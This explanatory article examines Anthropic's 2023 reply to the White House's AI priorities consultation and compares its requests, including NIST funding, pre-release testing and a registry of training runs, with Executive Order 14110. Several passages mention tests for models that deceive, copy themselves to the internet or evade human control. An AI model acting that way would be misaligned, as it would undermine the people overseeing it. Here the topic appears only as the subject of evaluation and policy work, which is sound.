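# Anthropic's 2023 filing to the White House on national AI priorities

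## The White House request and the public record of Anthropic's reply

In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what a national strategy for artificial intelligence should include, with replies due by 7 July. According to secondary accounts, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, urged more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It also reportedly asked for safety research and for testing of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Less than four months after the deadline, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, and NIST then set up an institute to test advanced models. Judging whether the government acted on Anthropic's requests first requires knowing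 what OSTP asked and what record exists of Anthropic's reply.

OSTP used a request for information (RFI), a public notice in which a federal agency asks for written comments. Nobody has to answer an RFI, and under the terms of OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an answer could not become a contract with the government. OSTP promised to consider every comment, but not to reply or to explain afterwards which comments had made a difference.

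*The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Blevins and Roan, 2023), a briefing for Congress, describes OSTP as an office that Congress created in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. It also coordinates science policy across the federal departments, and it has long borrowed staff from elsewhere because its own budget limits how many it can hire. OSTP has no money to give NIST. Anthropic could use the RFI to argue for a bigger NIST budget to the president's advisers, but Congress would still have to vote the funds. OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, would have understood the request because she had led NIST earlier in her career, as she told a House subcommittee that September in *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar* (2023).

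The comments were meant to inform the National AI Strategy, which the Biden administration was still developing. The strategy would address the benefits and risks of AI together and "pay particular attention to recent and projected advances in AI". The White House announced the RFI on 23 May in *Biden-Harris Administration Takes New Steps to Advance Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023), alongside an updated National AI R&D Strategic Plan. The R&D plan, which OSTP released the same day, is a separate, narrower document that serves as a roadmap for federal research spending.

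### The questions and the rules for answering them

The notice appeared in the Federal Register on 26 May and gave respondents six weeks to reply. OSTP grouped 28 questions under five themes: rights, safety and national security; equity and civil rights; democracy and civic participation; economic growth and jobs; and public services. It added a twenty-ninth question for anything the others had missed. The questions covered topics as varied as greenhouse-gas targets, minors and people with disabilities, competition in the market for advanced AI, and how tribal and local governments might use the technology.

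Anthropic's reported requests fall mostly under the first theme. In question 1, OSTP asked which measures, such as standards, regulations and investments, would protect people's rights and safety, and who should carry them out. A request for more NIST funding could have answered both parts. Question 2 was about how agencies and companies might apply two existing government documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, to particular kinds of system such as large language models. Question 3 was about voluntary or mandatory oversight, and OSTP mentioned registration, certification and licensing in other industries as possible models. A proposal to test frontier models before release would fit best there. Question 7 was about the national security risks of AI and how to reduce them.

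Safety research fits the request less well. OSTP told respondents that it had included few questions on AI research and development because it had recently consulted on that subject. Respondents could still ask for research funding as one of the "investments" in question 1, or under question 29, but OSTP was not mainly seeking such requests in this round.

OSTP allowed each organisation one response of at most ten pages, not counting the cover page and references, in type no smaller than 11 point. It asked respondents to state their name and what type of respondent they were, mark the numbers of the questions they were answering, and put the docket number at the top. (A docket is the numbered public file that holds a notice and its comments.) The docket number was OSTP-TECH-2023-0007, according to the letter that the Center for American Progress (2023), a Washington think tank, filed on 7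 July. OSTP took comments through regulations.gov and did not accept them by fax or email. Readers can check any supposed copy of Anthropic's reply against these rules.

OSTP's policy was to post every public comment in full on regulations.gov, so if Anthropic replied in the usual way, anyone should be able to find its reply there under the request's docket number.

### What the record shows of Anthropic's filing

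MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported shortly after the deadline that OSTP had received 491 comments. The article names four of the commenters: Google, IBM, the Information Technology Industry Council (a trade association) and the Bipartisan Policy Center (a think tank). Anthropic is not among them, but this is weak evidence that it did not comment, because the article does not identify who sent the other 487 comments.

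MeriTalk reports that Google and IBM both called for full implementation of NIST's risk framework and opposed a single new AI "super regulator". The trade association wanted NIST to lead work on technical standards. If Anthropic did write to OSTP in favour of NIST, it was one of several organisations to support the agency, some of them much larger companies. The idea of putting NIST at the centre of federal AI policy could therefore have come from any of them.

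No copy of Anthropic's reply has been found outside the docket, and whether the docket holds one is unconfirmed. The reply's date, length and signatory are therefore unknown, as are the questions it answered, and the summary of its contents given at the start relies only on secondary description. The summary is plausible because Anthropic was making much the same requests in other documents in 2023. But it is weak evidence of a separate filing, since someone who had read only those other documents could have written it.

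Some respondents published copies of their own replies, including the Center for American Progress and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In the latter's reply, *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence (Response to the OSTP Request for Information)*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues argued that frontier models need regulation of their own. Anthropic had publicised a reply to a different consultation within days of sending it, in *Charting a path to AI accountability*. If it did nothing similar for OSTP, that is a reason to doubt that it sent OSTP anything substantial, though only a mild one, since companies do not announce every letter they write to the government.

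A survey from the same year points the same way, and just as weakly. Wei, Moulange and colleagues, in *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, collected the public positions of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on how governments should handle AI. For Anthropic they list four policy documents:

- a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that ran its own AI consultation in spring 2023;
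- the blog post that summarised that comment;
- a memo, with its own blog post, urging the government to invest in NIST;
- an earlier comment to NIST for a study of the technology economy.

The survey lists no filing to OSTP. It does cover the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in late July 2023, two weeks after OSTP's deadline, so timing does not explain the gap. The team also knew about the consultation, because one of its four members, Lennart Heim, co-wrote the Centre for the Governance of AI's response to it.

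Still, the survey took nine person-hours, and its compilers warned that a longer search might have turned up more. A stronger reason to discount the omission is that the survey also leaves out Google's OSTP comment, whose contents MeriTalk described. It could just as easily have missed one from Anthropic.

A search for Anthropic's 2023 reply is likely to turn up a different letter first. Anthropic (2025) wrote to OSTP on 6 March 2025, under a different president, about an AI Action Plan. According to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, OSTP had issued that request on 6 February to carry out an executive order of President Trump's. Anthropic sent the 2025 letter by email, which the 2023 rules excluded. When the White House released the finished plan, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the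 company's response to OSTP's "prior request for information". The phrase refers to the request of February 2025, not that of May 2023, and Anthropic never claimed that its 2023 filing influenced the plan.

Anthropic commented to OSTP again in 2025, which adds to the confusion. Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* (2025) covers submissions by Google, IBM, Amazon and Anthropic on a new edition of the R&D Strategic Plan.

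### Earlier answers that also counted

Anthropic's views could also have reached the National AI Strategy through other consultations, regardless of what the docket contains. OSTP said in its notice that it would draw on five of them, covering the R&D plan, a proposed national computing resource for AI researchers, NTIA's inquiry into AI accountability, automated surveillance of workers, and biometric technologies. It told anyone who had already responded to one of these that it would consider their "prior input" in developing the strategy.

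In June, Anthropic answered NTIA with its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023). The comment is largely about evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. It also covers red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm. Under OSTP's own rule, the comment was an input to the strategy, even if Anthropic sent nothing to OSTP that summer.

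The clause may also explain why a separate reply is so hard to find. A company that had sent NTIA its detailed recommendations in June would have lost little by missing OSTP's July deadline, since OSTP had promised to consider them anyway. Some organisations probably wrote again to reach the White House directly or to raise matters outside NTIA's subject. Anthropic had at least one such matter, NIST's budget, but its memo on that did not respond to any of the five listed consultations, so the clause did not cover it. OSTP's promise would have applied to the detailed case for NIST funding only if Anthropic had made it again to NTIA or OSTP.

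OSTP said only that it would consider earlier input, without specifying who in the office would read the NTIA comments or how much weight it would give them relative to the 491 new comments.

### What became of the National AI Strategy

The White House appears never to have published the strategy, and no announcement that it was dropped has surfaced. Documents from the following months suggest that the executive order gradually replaced it.

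In August 2023 the Center for American Progress (2023) followed up its July letter with a policy brief telling the White House that the National AI Strategy should turn the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into binding law, include a national jobs plan and address the risks of discrimination. In September Prabhakar gave Congress a long account of the administration's work on AI, covering the Bill of Rights blueprint, the NIST framework, the companies' voluntary commitments, the new R&D plan and forthcoming guidance on how agencies should use AI. She also looked ahead to an executive order and legislation. She did not mention a National AI Strategy, although less than four months earlier her office had asked the public to help write one.

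On 10 October the law firm Crowell & Moring was still telling clients, in *Navigating the AI Landscape* (2023), about the administration's efforts to develop the strategy. In the same month Nextgov's *Biden administration angles to 'lead the world' with upcoming AI policy* (2023) said the coming executive order "aims to establish a national strategy". That is a journalist's description, and no official is on record saying that the order replaced the strategy, but it is consistent with Prabhakar's silence and the timing.

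President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It placed over 100 requirements on federal agencies, according to GAO, the audit office that works for Congress. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and his administration then ran a consultation for its own plan.

Since there is no finished strategy to check for Anthropic's requests or anyone else's, the executive order is the nearest substitute. It is a fair one because OSTP had asked for comments on "future actions on AI" as well as on the strategy, and that wording is broad enough to include an executive order.

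## What Anthropic asked the government to do in 2023

The text of the OSTP filing is not available to quote, so the best guide to its three reported requests is Anthropic's other statements from the same months. Anthropic published a memo on NIST's budget in April 2023 and answered NTIA's inquiry in June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 25 July.

### Money for NIST

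Anthropic's first and most specific request was for more NIST funding and staff. In *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), the company asked the House and Senate subcommittees that fund the Commerce Department for $15 million more for NIST's AI programmes than in fiscal 2023, and for 22 more posts, which would have doubled NIST's AI staff. NIST had already requested $5 million of the money and, by Anthropic's estimate, 11 of the posts for fiscal 2024, so Anthropic was asking for a further $10 million and about 11 posts. These figures are approximate because in some years NIST combined AI with other programmes in its budget submissions.

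Anthropic based its case on NIST's budget history. Congress had last met NIST's AI request in full in the fiscal 2020 round, which brought 12 new posts at the start of 2021. Staffing levelled off from early 2022, and NIST began asking for less. It had sought $25 million for fiscal 2021 but only a $5 million increase for fiscal 2024. Anthropic could present its proposal as a return to what NIST had recently wanted. The proposed increase was also small by the industry's standards, at a twentieth of the $300 million that Google had reportedly invested in Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley cited that figure from press reports at the July hearing, and Amodei said it sounded "broadly correct".

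With the money Anthropic requested, NIST would catalogue the evaluations that companies and universities already used. It would then check whether they were scientifically valid, including whether technical choices in running them changed the results, and design new ones where they fell short. Anthropic also wanted NIST to write standards for finding vulnerabilities and for disclosure, work with allies on international standards, and keep its AI Risk Management Framework up to date. The most concrete proposal was a testbed for large language models, modelled on NIST's long-running test of facial recognition systems. Developers could volunteer to use it to catch dangers before release and compare their models with the best available.

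That is a lot of work for 22 people. Anthropic said in its June comment to NTIA that seven doctoral students and a professor spent about two and a half person-years building the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a single multiple-choice test of social bias. At that rate, 22 people could build about nine such tests a year if they did nothing else.

Anthropic's accompanying blog post, *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), explains why the company started with measurement. A rule that keeps dangerous models off the market needs a safety threshold and a test that shows whether a model meets it. There were no widely agreed tests for language models. Some of their capabilities and risks emerged abruptly as developers trained larger models, and researchers found others only after release. If Congress had written the rule before such tests existed, regulators would have had no reliable way to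 apply it.

The argument works for rules about what a model can do, but less well for other rules. A regulator can require companies to register large training projects or report accidents without measuring any model's capabilities. Anthropic proposed such a registration rule two months later.

A wish to put off regulation is not a convincing explanation for the memo's call for measurement. Anthropic did present NIST funding as a simpler, "shovel ready" alternative to ideas such as a new federal agency or a pause in AI development, and the testbed it proposed was voluntary. But it also described the funding as a complement to audits and legislation, and by June it was asking for legal mandates.

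Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost* that it was "a little weird" for a company like his to make such a proposal. He argued that without more funding for NIST, industry would end up doing most of the measuring because it was doing most of the spending. That is a good reason for a public body to do the work, even though Anthropic might have benefited, since a company that promotes its models as safe could expect to do well in a public test.

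In its June comment, Anthropic referred NTIA to the memo and called NIST "a natural home" for government work on evaluations. OSTP therefore received the NIST request at least by reference, although the comment gives no dollar figure.

### Testing before release

Anthropic's June comment begins by criticizing the tests then in use. Multiple-choice tests were easy to score, but developers learned little from them about real use, because people do not normally give chatbots multiple-choice questions. Red teamers might fail to draw out dangerous information that a model contained. Some evaluations used software to score answers, and one such scorer flagged harmless content in African American Vernacular as toxic. Anthropic warned that many people outside the AI companies thought the science of testing models was more mature than it was.

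Anthropic proposed that oversight increase with a model's risk. Governments would first fund tests for dangerous capabilities such as deception and autonomy. A test of autonomy might check whether a model could upload itself to the internet and earn money. Further research would establish a risk threshold, and the law would then require developers to evaluate every model against it. Developers could release a model that fell below the threshold once they showed that it met existing safety standards. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators. Anthropic did not say where the threshold should lie or who would judge the safeguards.

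The company also wanted the law to require external red teaming before an advanced model could be released. NIST could run it centrally, or outside researchers could do it through remote access to the models. But Anthropic wanted good external testers to be available before the requirement took effect, because nearly everyone with the necessary skills worked at AI companies. That is reasonable, since compulsory tests by unskilled testers could give false reassurance. But Anthropic set no date. If AI companies employ most of the experts, they have considerable influence over how soon anyone else can do the testing, and so over when the requirement begins. Anthropic suggested that companies and auditors exchange staff, and acknowledged that this would create conflicts of interest.

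Anthropic also argued that outside auditors should be able to fine-tune the models they examined, which would require more access than an ordinary customer gets. Fine-tuning is further training on data for a specific task. A model can often do new and harder tasks afterward, and someone with bad intentions could fine-tune it too. Anthropic was building a way for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had been testing its models since November 2022, to fine-tune them without direct access to their weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

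Anthropic also proposed a confidential government registry of large training runs. Before training began, a developer would report details such as the model's size and type, the computing power involved, the expected completion date and the safety plan. Anthropic suggested 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations) as a plausible cut-off for the time being. Elsewhere in the comment, it argued that rules based mainly on computing power would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and it treated the cut-off as a stopgap until better evaluations existed. Anthropic's blog post summarising the comment softened the proposal's heading from "Require" to "Establish" pre-registration but described the same registry.

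Anthropic also asked regulators to explain how existing antitrust law applied to cooperation on safety, but it did not ask for an exemption. Rival companies that agree on common safety standards risk breaking laws against collusion.

By late July the company was asking for more. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) told senators that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. Anthropic and other companies had just promised the White House to do this kind of testing voluntarily. Amodei said Congress could require it for all models and allow the release of only those that passed. He accepted that this might substantially slow AI development, and that such a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome".

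Amodei's main reason was the risk of biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether language models could supply the specialist knowledge needed for certain steps in making them. The models of 2023 could supply some of this knowledge, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from recent progress, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all of it within two to three years. He wanted tests for biological, cyber and radiological dangers to take priority, along with other tests for bias, privacy and loss of control. He described the study only in outline and offered senators private briefings, so the public could not check much of this evidence.

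A legal pass mark is hard to reconcile with the advice Anthropic gave NTIA a month earlier, in June. Anthropic had urged policymakers not to write "static standards" and had described the search for a model's hidden capabilities as joint research between auditors and companies, at least in the near term. Amodei partly addressed this when senators questioned him. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing, he wanted the testing process to have "some living element" so that regulators could replace a test that turned out to be unreliable. He compared the situation to the early years of flight, when nobody yet knew what made aircraft crash, and said he did not know the best way to design such a system.

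Amodei suggested that NIST oversee the process, because its mandate is measurement and evaluation. NIST has no power to keep a product off the market, so Congress would have had to give that power to NIST or another body. Amodei told the subcommittee that he was "very agnostic" about whether to create a new agency or extend the authority of existing ones, provided that it happened fast, and he named 2025 and 2026 as target dates. The other two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wanted a dedicated agency, as did the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal.

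OpenAI had also been more specific about institutions. In May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences for the most capable AI work, according to the collection *AI labs' statements on governance*. Like Anthropic, he wanted models to pass specific tests before release. Anthropic did not ask for licences, but requiring a model to pass a government-backed test before it goes on sale is close to requiring a licence.

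Amodei's first recommendation to the Senate was that the United States protect the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers, against theft and hostile use. This recommendation does not appear in secondary accounts of the OSTP filing, so either Anthropic left it out or those accounts are incomplete.

Anthropic has continued to emphasize testing. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark says that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" that third parties should test AI systems and that the results should inform standards and policy. Unlike Amodei in 2023, he does not say that a model must pass before release.

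### Safety research and computing for academics

The third reported request was for safety research, which in Anthropic's 2023 documents mostly means evaluations and interpretability. Evaluations study the outputs a model produces for given inputs, while interpretability research tries to explain the model's behaviour from its internal workings. Anthropic hoped that interpretability could eventually reveal deception or unknown capabilities before a model's release. It was most interested in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network into algorithms that a person can understand. It compared this work to biological research in medicine, which helps people make safer drugs even though regulators can test a drug without fully understanding how it works.

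Anthropic wanted government grants for interpretability research but opposed any immediate rule requiring it of models. No developer could have complied with such a rule, and nobody knew how to measure interpretability. But the company said that requiring some degree of explainability from models above a certain capability level might be reasonable in future.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in these proposals. In the same comment it told NTIA that it "leads research on mechanistic interpretability". Grants would enlarge the field it hired from, and a later explainability rule would favour whichever company was furthest ahead. Anthropic might also have received some of the money. In its summary of recommendations it listed companies, universities and nonprofits as possible grant recipients, but in a later answer it proposed funding work at universities and nonprofits "in collaboration with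 companies". The second version would have reduced the conflict of interest.

Anthropic argued that grants would let people outside the leading companies do meaningful work on smaller models. This is a fair answer to the charge of self-interest, because the grants would spread expertise in which Anthropic had a lead. But the argument is in tension with Anthropic's description of itself in the same document. There the company justified building large models by saying that they are "qualitatively different from smaller models" and that safety research therefore has to use them. If so, some of what academics learned from small models would not apply to the systems that worried Anthropic most.

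Interpretability research may also speed up AI development. Someone who understands why a network works may see how to build a better one, and academics normally publish their results, where developers who care little about safety can read them. Restricting the grants to small models would not remove this risk, because findings that carry over to large models well enough to make them safer could also make them more capable. Anthropic did not address this in its June comment. The concern is plausible but speculative, and it has to be weighed against the danger of deploying powerful systems that nobody understands. It is a better reason to be careful about what researchers publish than to refuse to fund them.

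Anthropic's other research request would have eased the problem with small models. The company supported the National AI Research Resource, a proposed pool of computing power for researchers outside the large companies. Universities could no longer afford to train frontier models, and Anthropic warned NTIA that without public investment "a handful of private actors" with mainly commercial motives would control AI's future. Amodei told the Senate that the resource could also fund research on testing that was independent of any company. Anthropic had already covered the subject in a comment on the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, another of OSTP's inputs, so this was probably the 2023 request that OSTP knew best.

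### How binding the requests were

Most of the funding Anthropic requested would not have required companies to do anything. Congress could have paid for NIST's new staff, interpretability grants and academic computing through ordinary spending bills. The NIST testbed was voluntary for developers, and regulators could have issued antitrust guidance without a new law.

The testing proposals were firmer, but external red teaming would become compulsory only once there were enough outside testers, and evaluation against a risk threshold only once researchers had worked out the threshold. Two other proposals could have started sooner. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their evaluation methods and results "in the near-term", confidentially if necessary, and it already had a provisional cut-off for the registry of training runs. In their survey of company positions, Wei and colleagues judged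 that compulsory disclosure would need new legislation and that the registry and compulsory red teaming might, so the White House could not have adopted the whole list on its own.

Amodei's July proposal was the strictest because it would have let the government block a release. He made it at a hearing where Blumenthal called the companies' promises to the White House "unspecific and unenforceable" and said he wanted to write enforceable laws.

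OSTP's deadline was 7 July, after Anthropic's June comment and before the Senate hearing. Secondary accounts say that Anthropic asked OSTP for testing of frontier models. This could mean the voluntary testbed Anthropic proposed in April, the phased requirements from June, or the pass-or-fail rule from late July. The June version is the most likely because it was the company's most recent written position at the time, but only the text of the filing could confirm this.

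## How far the requests can be traced into Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 overlaps with much of what Anthropic asked for in 2023, but it gave NIST no money and did not require models to pass a safety test before release. The table compares the order with requests in Anthropic's other documents and Amodei's Senate testimony.

| Request | Executive Order 14110 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| More money and staff for NIST | New tasks for NIST, no money | Missing |
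| NIST evaluations, standards and a testbed | NIST guidelines and benchmarks, help with testbeds | Close |
| Registration of training runs above 10^26 operations | Reports on training above 10^26 operations | Close |
| Compulsory outside red teaming before release | Reports of red-team results | Weaker |
| A safety test that models must pass before release | No such test | Missing |
| Computing power for academics | A pilot of the National AI Research Resource | Partial |
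| Grants for interpretability research | None in the safety provisions | Missing |

### The order beside the requests

Section 4.1 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) is closest to Anthropic's plans for NIST, and Anthropic had asked for something similar on nearly every point. It gave the agency 270 days to adapt its AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI and to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biology. NIST also had to write red-teaming guidelines for developers and, with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, help make testbeds available.

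These guidelines were advisory, but in its June comment to NTIA, Anthropic had recommended requiring developers of frontier models to follow strict standards for secure software, such as NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. The president told NIST only to write an AI companion guide to that framework.

The president could assign NIST this work but not fund it, because only Congress can appropriate money. A neighbouring clause reflects this limit by requiring the Energy Department to carry out its own plan for AI testing tools only as far as "available appropriations" allowed. The order therefore made the problem in Anthropic's April memo more pressing, since NIST now had more to do with the same budget. Six days after the signing, Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) welcomed NIST's new tasks as "in line with our previous calls" and added that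 more funding would help the agency carry them out.

Section 4.2 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidelines. Until NIST had written those guidelines, developers had to report any tests they had run for certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and self-replication. But section 4.2 did not expressly require them to run such tests or bring in outsiders, and it did not stop them from releasing a model that did badly. In June Anthropic had wanted developers that found dangerous capabilities to halt deployment if their safeguards were inadequate, and in July Amodei had suggested that Congress require new models to pass safety tests before release.

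The order left room for stricter rules later. Its guiding principles call for ways to test AI systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use". Section 4.4 gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to study whether AI could help people make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, which was Amodei's main worry in July. The department had to consult AI companies, among others, and recommend to the president how to regulate models that pose these risks, including any requirements for safety evaluations.

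Section 5.2 of the order launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource. Anthropic said in its November post that it had supported the resource since its founding, along with the CREATE AI Act, a related bill in Congress. Section 4, which holds the order's safety provisions, contains neither grants for interpretability research nor the antitrust guidance that Anthropic wanted for companies that cooperate on safety.

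### The rule on reporting training runs

A match does not show that Anthropic caused a provision. Four questions help to judge that:

- Did the idea predate the filing?
- Did other respondents ask for it?
- Does any official or official document credit Anthropic?
- Could the idea have reached the White House by another route?

The training-run rule is the best case to work through, because the order and Anthropic's proposal share an exact number.

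Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to set up the rule within 90 days, covering companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training and weights against theft and attack, and their red-team results.

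Until Commerce set its own criteria, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days.

Anthropic's June proposal used 10^26 for the same purpose and also treated it as provisional, but the two lists of required information differ. Anthropic suggested asking for the expected completion date, the procedures for monitoring and halting a run, and the names of the people responsible. Section 4.2 mentions none of these. The White House asked for more information about security and test results. It also relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over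 industry for national defence. This avoided the need for a new law, which a registry might have required, according to the 2023 survey of company positions.

The general idea predates Anthropic's filing to OSTP. Matheny (2023), *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, presented a version of it to a Senate committee in March 2023. Matheny was president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. He suggested that the government consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware went and what people used it for. He proposed no threshold and no registration of individual training runs, so Anthropic's June version is much closer to the final rule.

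Even the 10^26 threshold may not have come from Anthropic. In September 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had earlier worked at OSTP, recommended security rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). He called that "several times larger than any AI system made before". If he was right, the largest existing models fell between 10^25 and 10^26, and 10^26 was the first power of ten that would exempt them all. Anyone who wanted a round number just above those models could have chosen it without reading Anthropic's comment. Still, Alstott used the threshold to trigger security rules and independent assessments, and tied his reporting requirement to computing clusters. Anthropic had used it three months earlier to trigger reports on training runs, and the White House then used it the same way.

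At least two other respondents to OSTP wanted similar oversight. Schuett and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, said developers should have to report training runs above a certain threshold, and companies that sell computing power should have to check the identity of very large customers. In *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (2023), Fist, Depp and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed similar customer checks, thresholds for identifying frontier models, and tracking of the data centres that could train them. They suggested counting computing operations because officials can apply that measure before training begins, but warned that better algorithms would gradually let developers build dangerous models with less computing.

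On clusters and cloud customers, the order is closer to the two research groups' comments than to Anthropic's. Besides the cluster rule, it required Commerce to propose regulations under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. Anthropic had suggested only that the government "explore" further measures such as a registry of advanced chips.

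Google and IBM wanted a different approach. MeriTalk quotes IBM's advice to write rules for particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself". The order's reporting duty, which depends on how much computing a developer uses in training, goes against that advice. Both companies also opposed a single AI regulator, whereas Fist and colleagues wanted Congress to create one for frontier AI. The order created no such regulator and divided the work among existing departments. This matches Google and IBM's position, but it is weak evidence that they influenced the order, because the president could hardly have created an agency with licensing powers without Congress.

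No official has publicly credited Anthropic with the reporting rule, and the order's safety provisions name no company. Anthropic did not claim credit either. Its November post discusses the NIST tasks and the research pilot but not the reporting rule, the provision that most resembles one of Anthropic's proposals. The company was more forthcoming in 2025 about the Trump administration's AI plan.

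RAND has a better-documented connection to the drafting. In a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, wrote that Matheny had openly said RAND helped the White House draft the order. Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. According to the letter, a RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Nobody has documented even that level of involvement by Anthropic.

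Cruz's letter is hostile to the order, which he presents as part of a censorship campaign, and he overstates when he says that it includes all six of Alstott's recommendations. The order covers computing clusters, model security and synthetic gene screening, all of which Alstott had raised. But section 4 contains neither the independent assessment he wanted before release nor his protected channel for companies to share safety problems.

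RAND's role does not rule out Anthropic's influence, because the two organisations had links. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while working at the White House in 2021 and 2022, recruited Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University researcher, to help with AI policy. Both came from a Georgetown research centre that depended almost entirely on money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

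Anthropic's ideas could have reached the order through these links. But donors often support people who already agree with them, as the Examiner acknowledges, and such people could have come up with the same proposals on their own. The article is also mostly about export controls on chips, not the reporting rule.

Anthropic also had direct access to the White House. Amodei attended a meeting there with other AI chief executives in May, two months before OSTP's 7 July deadline for comments. On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies had almost certainly been discussing the wording with officials while OSTP was still collecting comments. The president signed the order on 30 October.

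*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight commitments by the companies, including internal and external red teaming, sharing information with governments and one another, and protecting unreleased model weights. At first the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, much as the order's 10^26 threshold later would. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. Section 4.2 made some of them legal duties by requiring developers to tell the government about their red-team results and the security of their weights. The commitments are a more likely source for those requirements than any public comment.

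Under the order, developers above the threshold had to describe their security measures to the government, even if they never published them. Wang and colleagues' later scoring suggests what this legal duty could add. They checked 16 signatories against 30 indicators, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, but only 17% for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that they found no public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise, since it may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret.

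The shared number makes it plausible that Anthropic influenced the reporting rule, but it is much weaker evidence that the OSTP filing did. Officials could have found the same number in the June comment, which OSTP had promised to take into account, or heard it from Anthropic in person.

### NIST, red teaming and academic computing

The other matches are weaker evidence of influence because more people had asked for the same things. Anthropic had set out its plans for NIST in April, and NIST already had its risk framework when OSTP invited comments. Anthropic could fairly say that the order was in line with its earlier calls, but so could Google, IBM and the trade association that had backed NIST in their comments to OSTP.

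Outside testing also had several supporters. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to have external experts examine frontier models. Fist and colleagues favoured independent evaluators who might also fine-tune the models, much as Anthropic had told NTIA. By late July, seven companies had given the White House a commitment to external red teaming, so it did not need a comment from Anthropic to put the idea on its agenda.

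The case for Anthropic's influence is weakest on academic computing. The government had already consulted the public about the National AI Research Resource before OSTP issued its request, and Google's reply asked Congress to authorise and fund such a resource. Another respondent, the Center for American Progress, called for an executive order itself, urging the president in its July letter to sign one on AI "immediately".

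### What research on public comments can show

Research on public comments gives some idea of how often they change policy, but it cannot show what happened to one filing. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) examines a consultation that the order prompted on AI models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA asked some 52 questions and received about 300 responses, most of which addressed only one or two questions. Aaronson found that the agency did not respond to the comments or give any details about them in its final report of July 2024.

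Her study covers a different agency and a later consultation, and it cannot show that officials ignored what they read, since they may have used a comment without mentioning it. But if agencies often leave comments unacknowledged, the lack of official credit is weak evidence against Anthropic's influence.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied a much larger set of 2,664 comments in 40 federal consultations related to AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length. Universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. They concluded that public comments alone are probably not how companies overwhelm regulators with technical information.

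That result is about the evidence people send to agencies, not what agencies do with it. The team included only consultations that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. OSTP's request may not qualify, because the strategy it was meant to inform never appeared.

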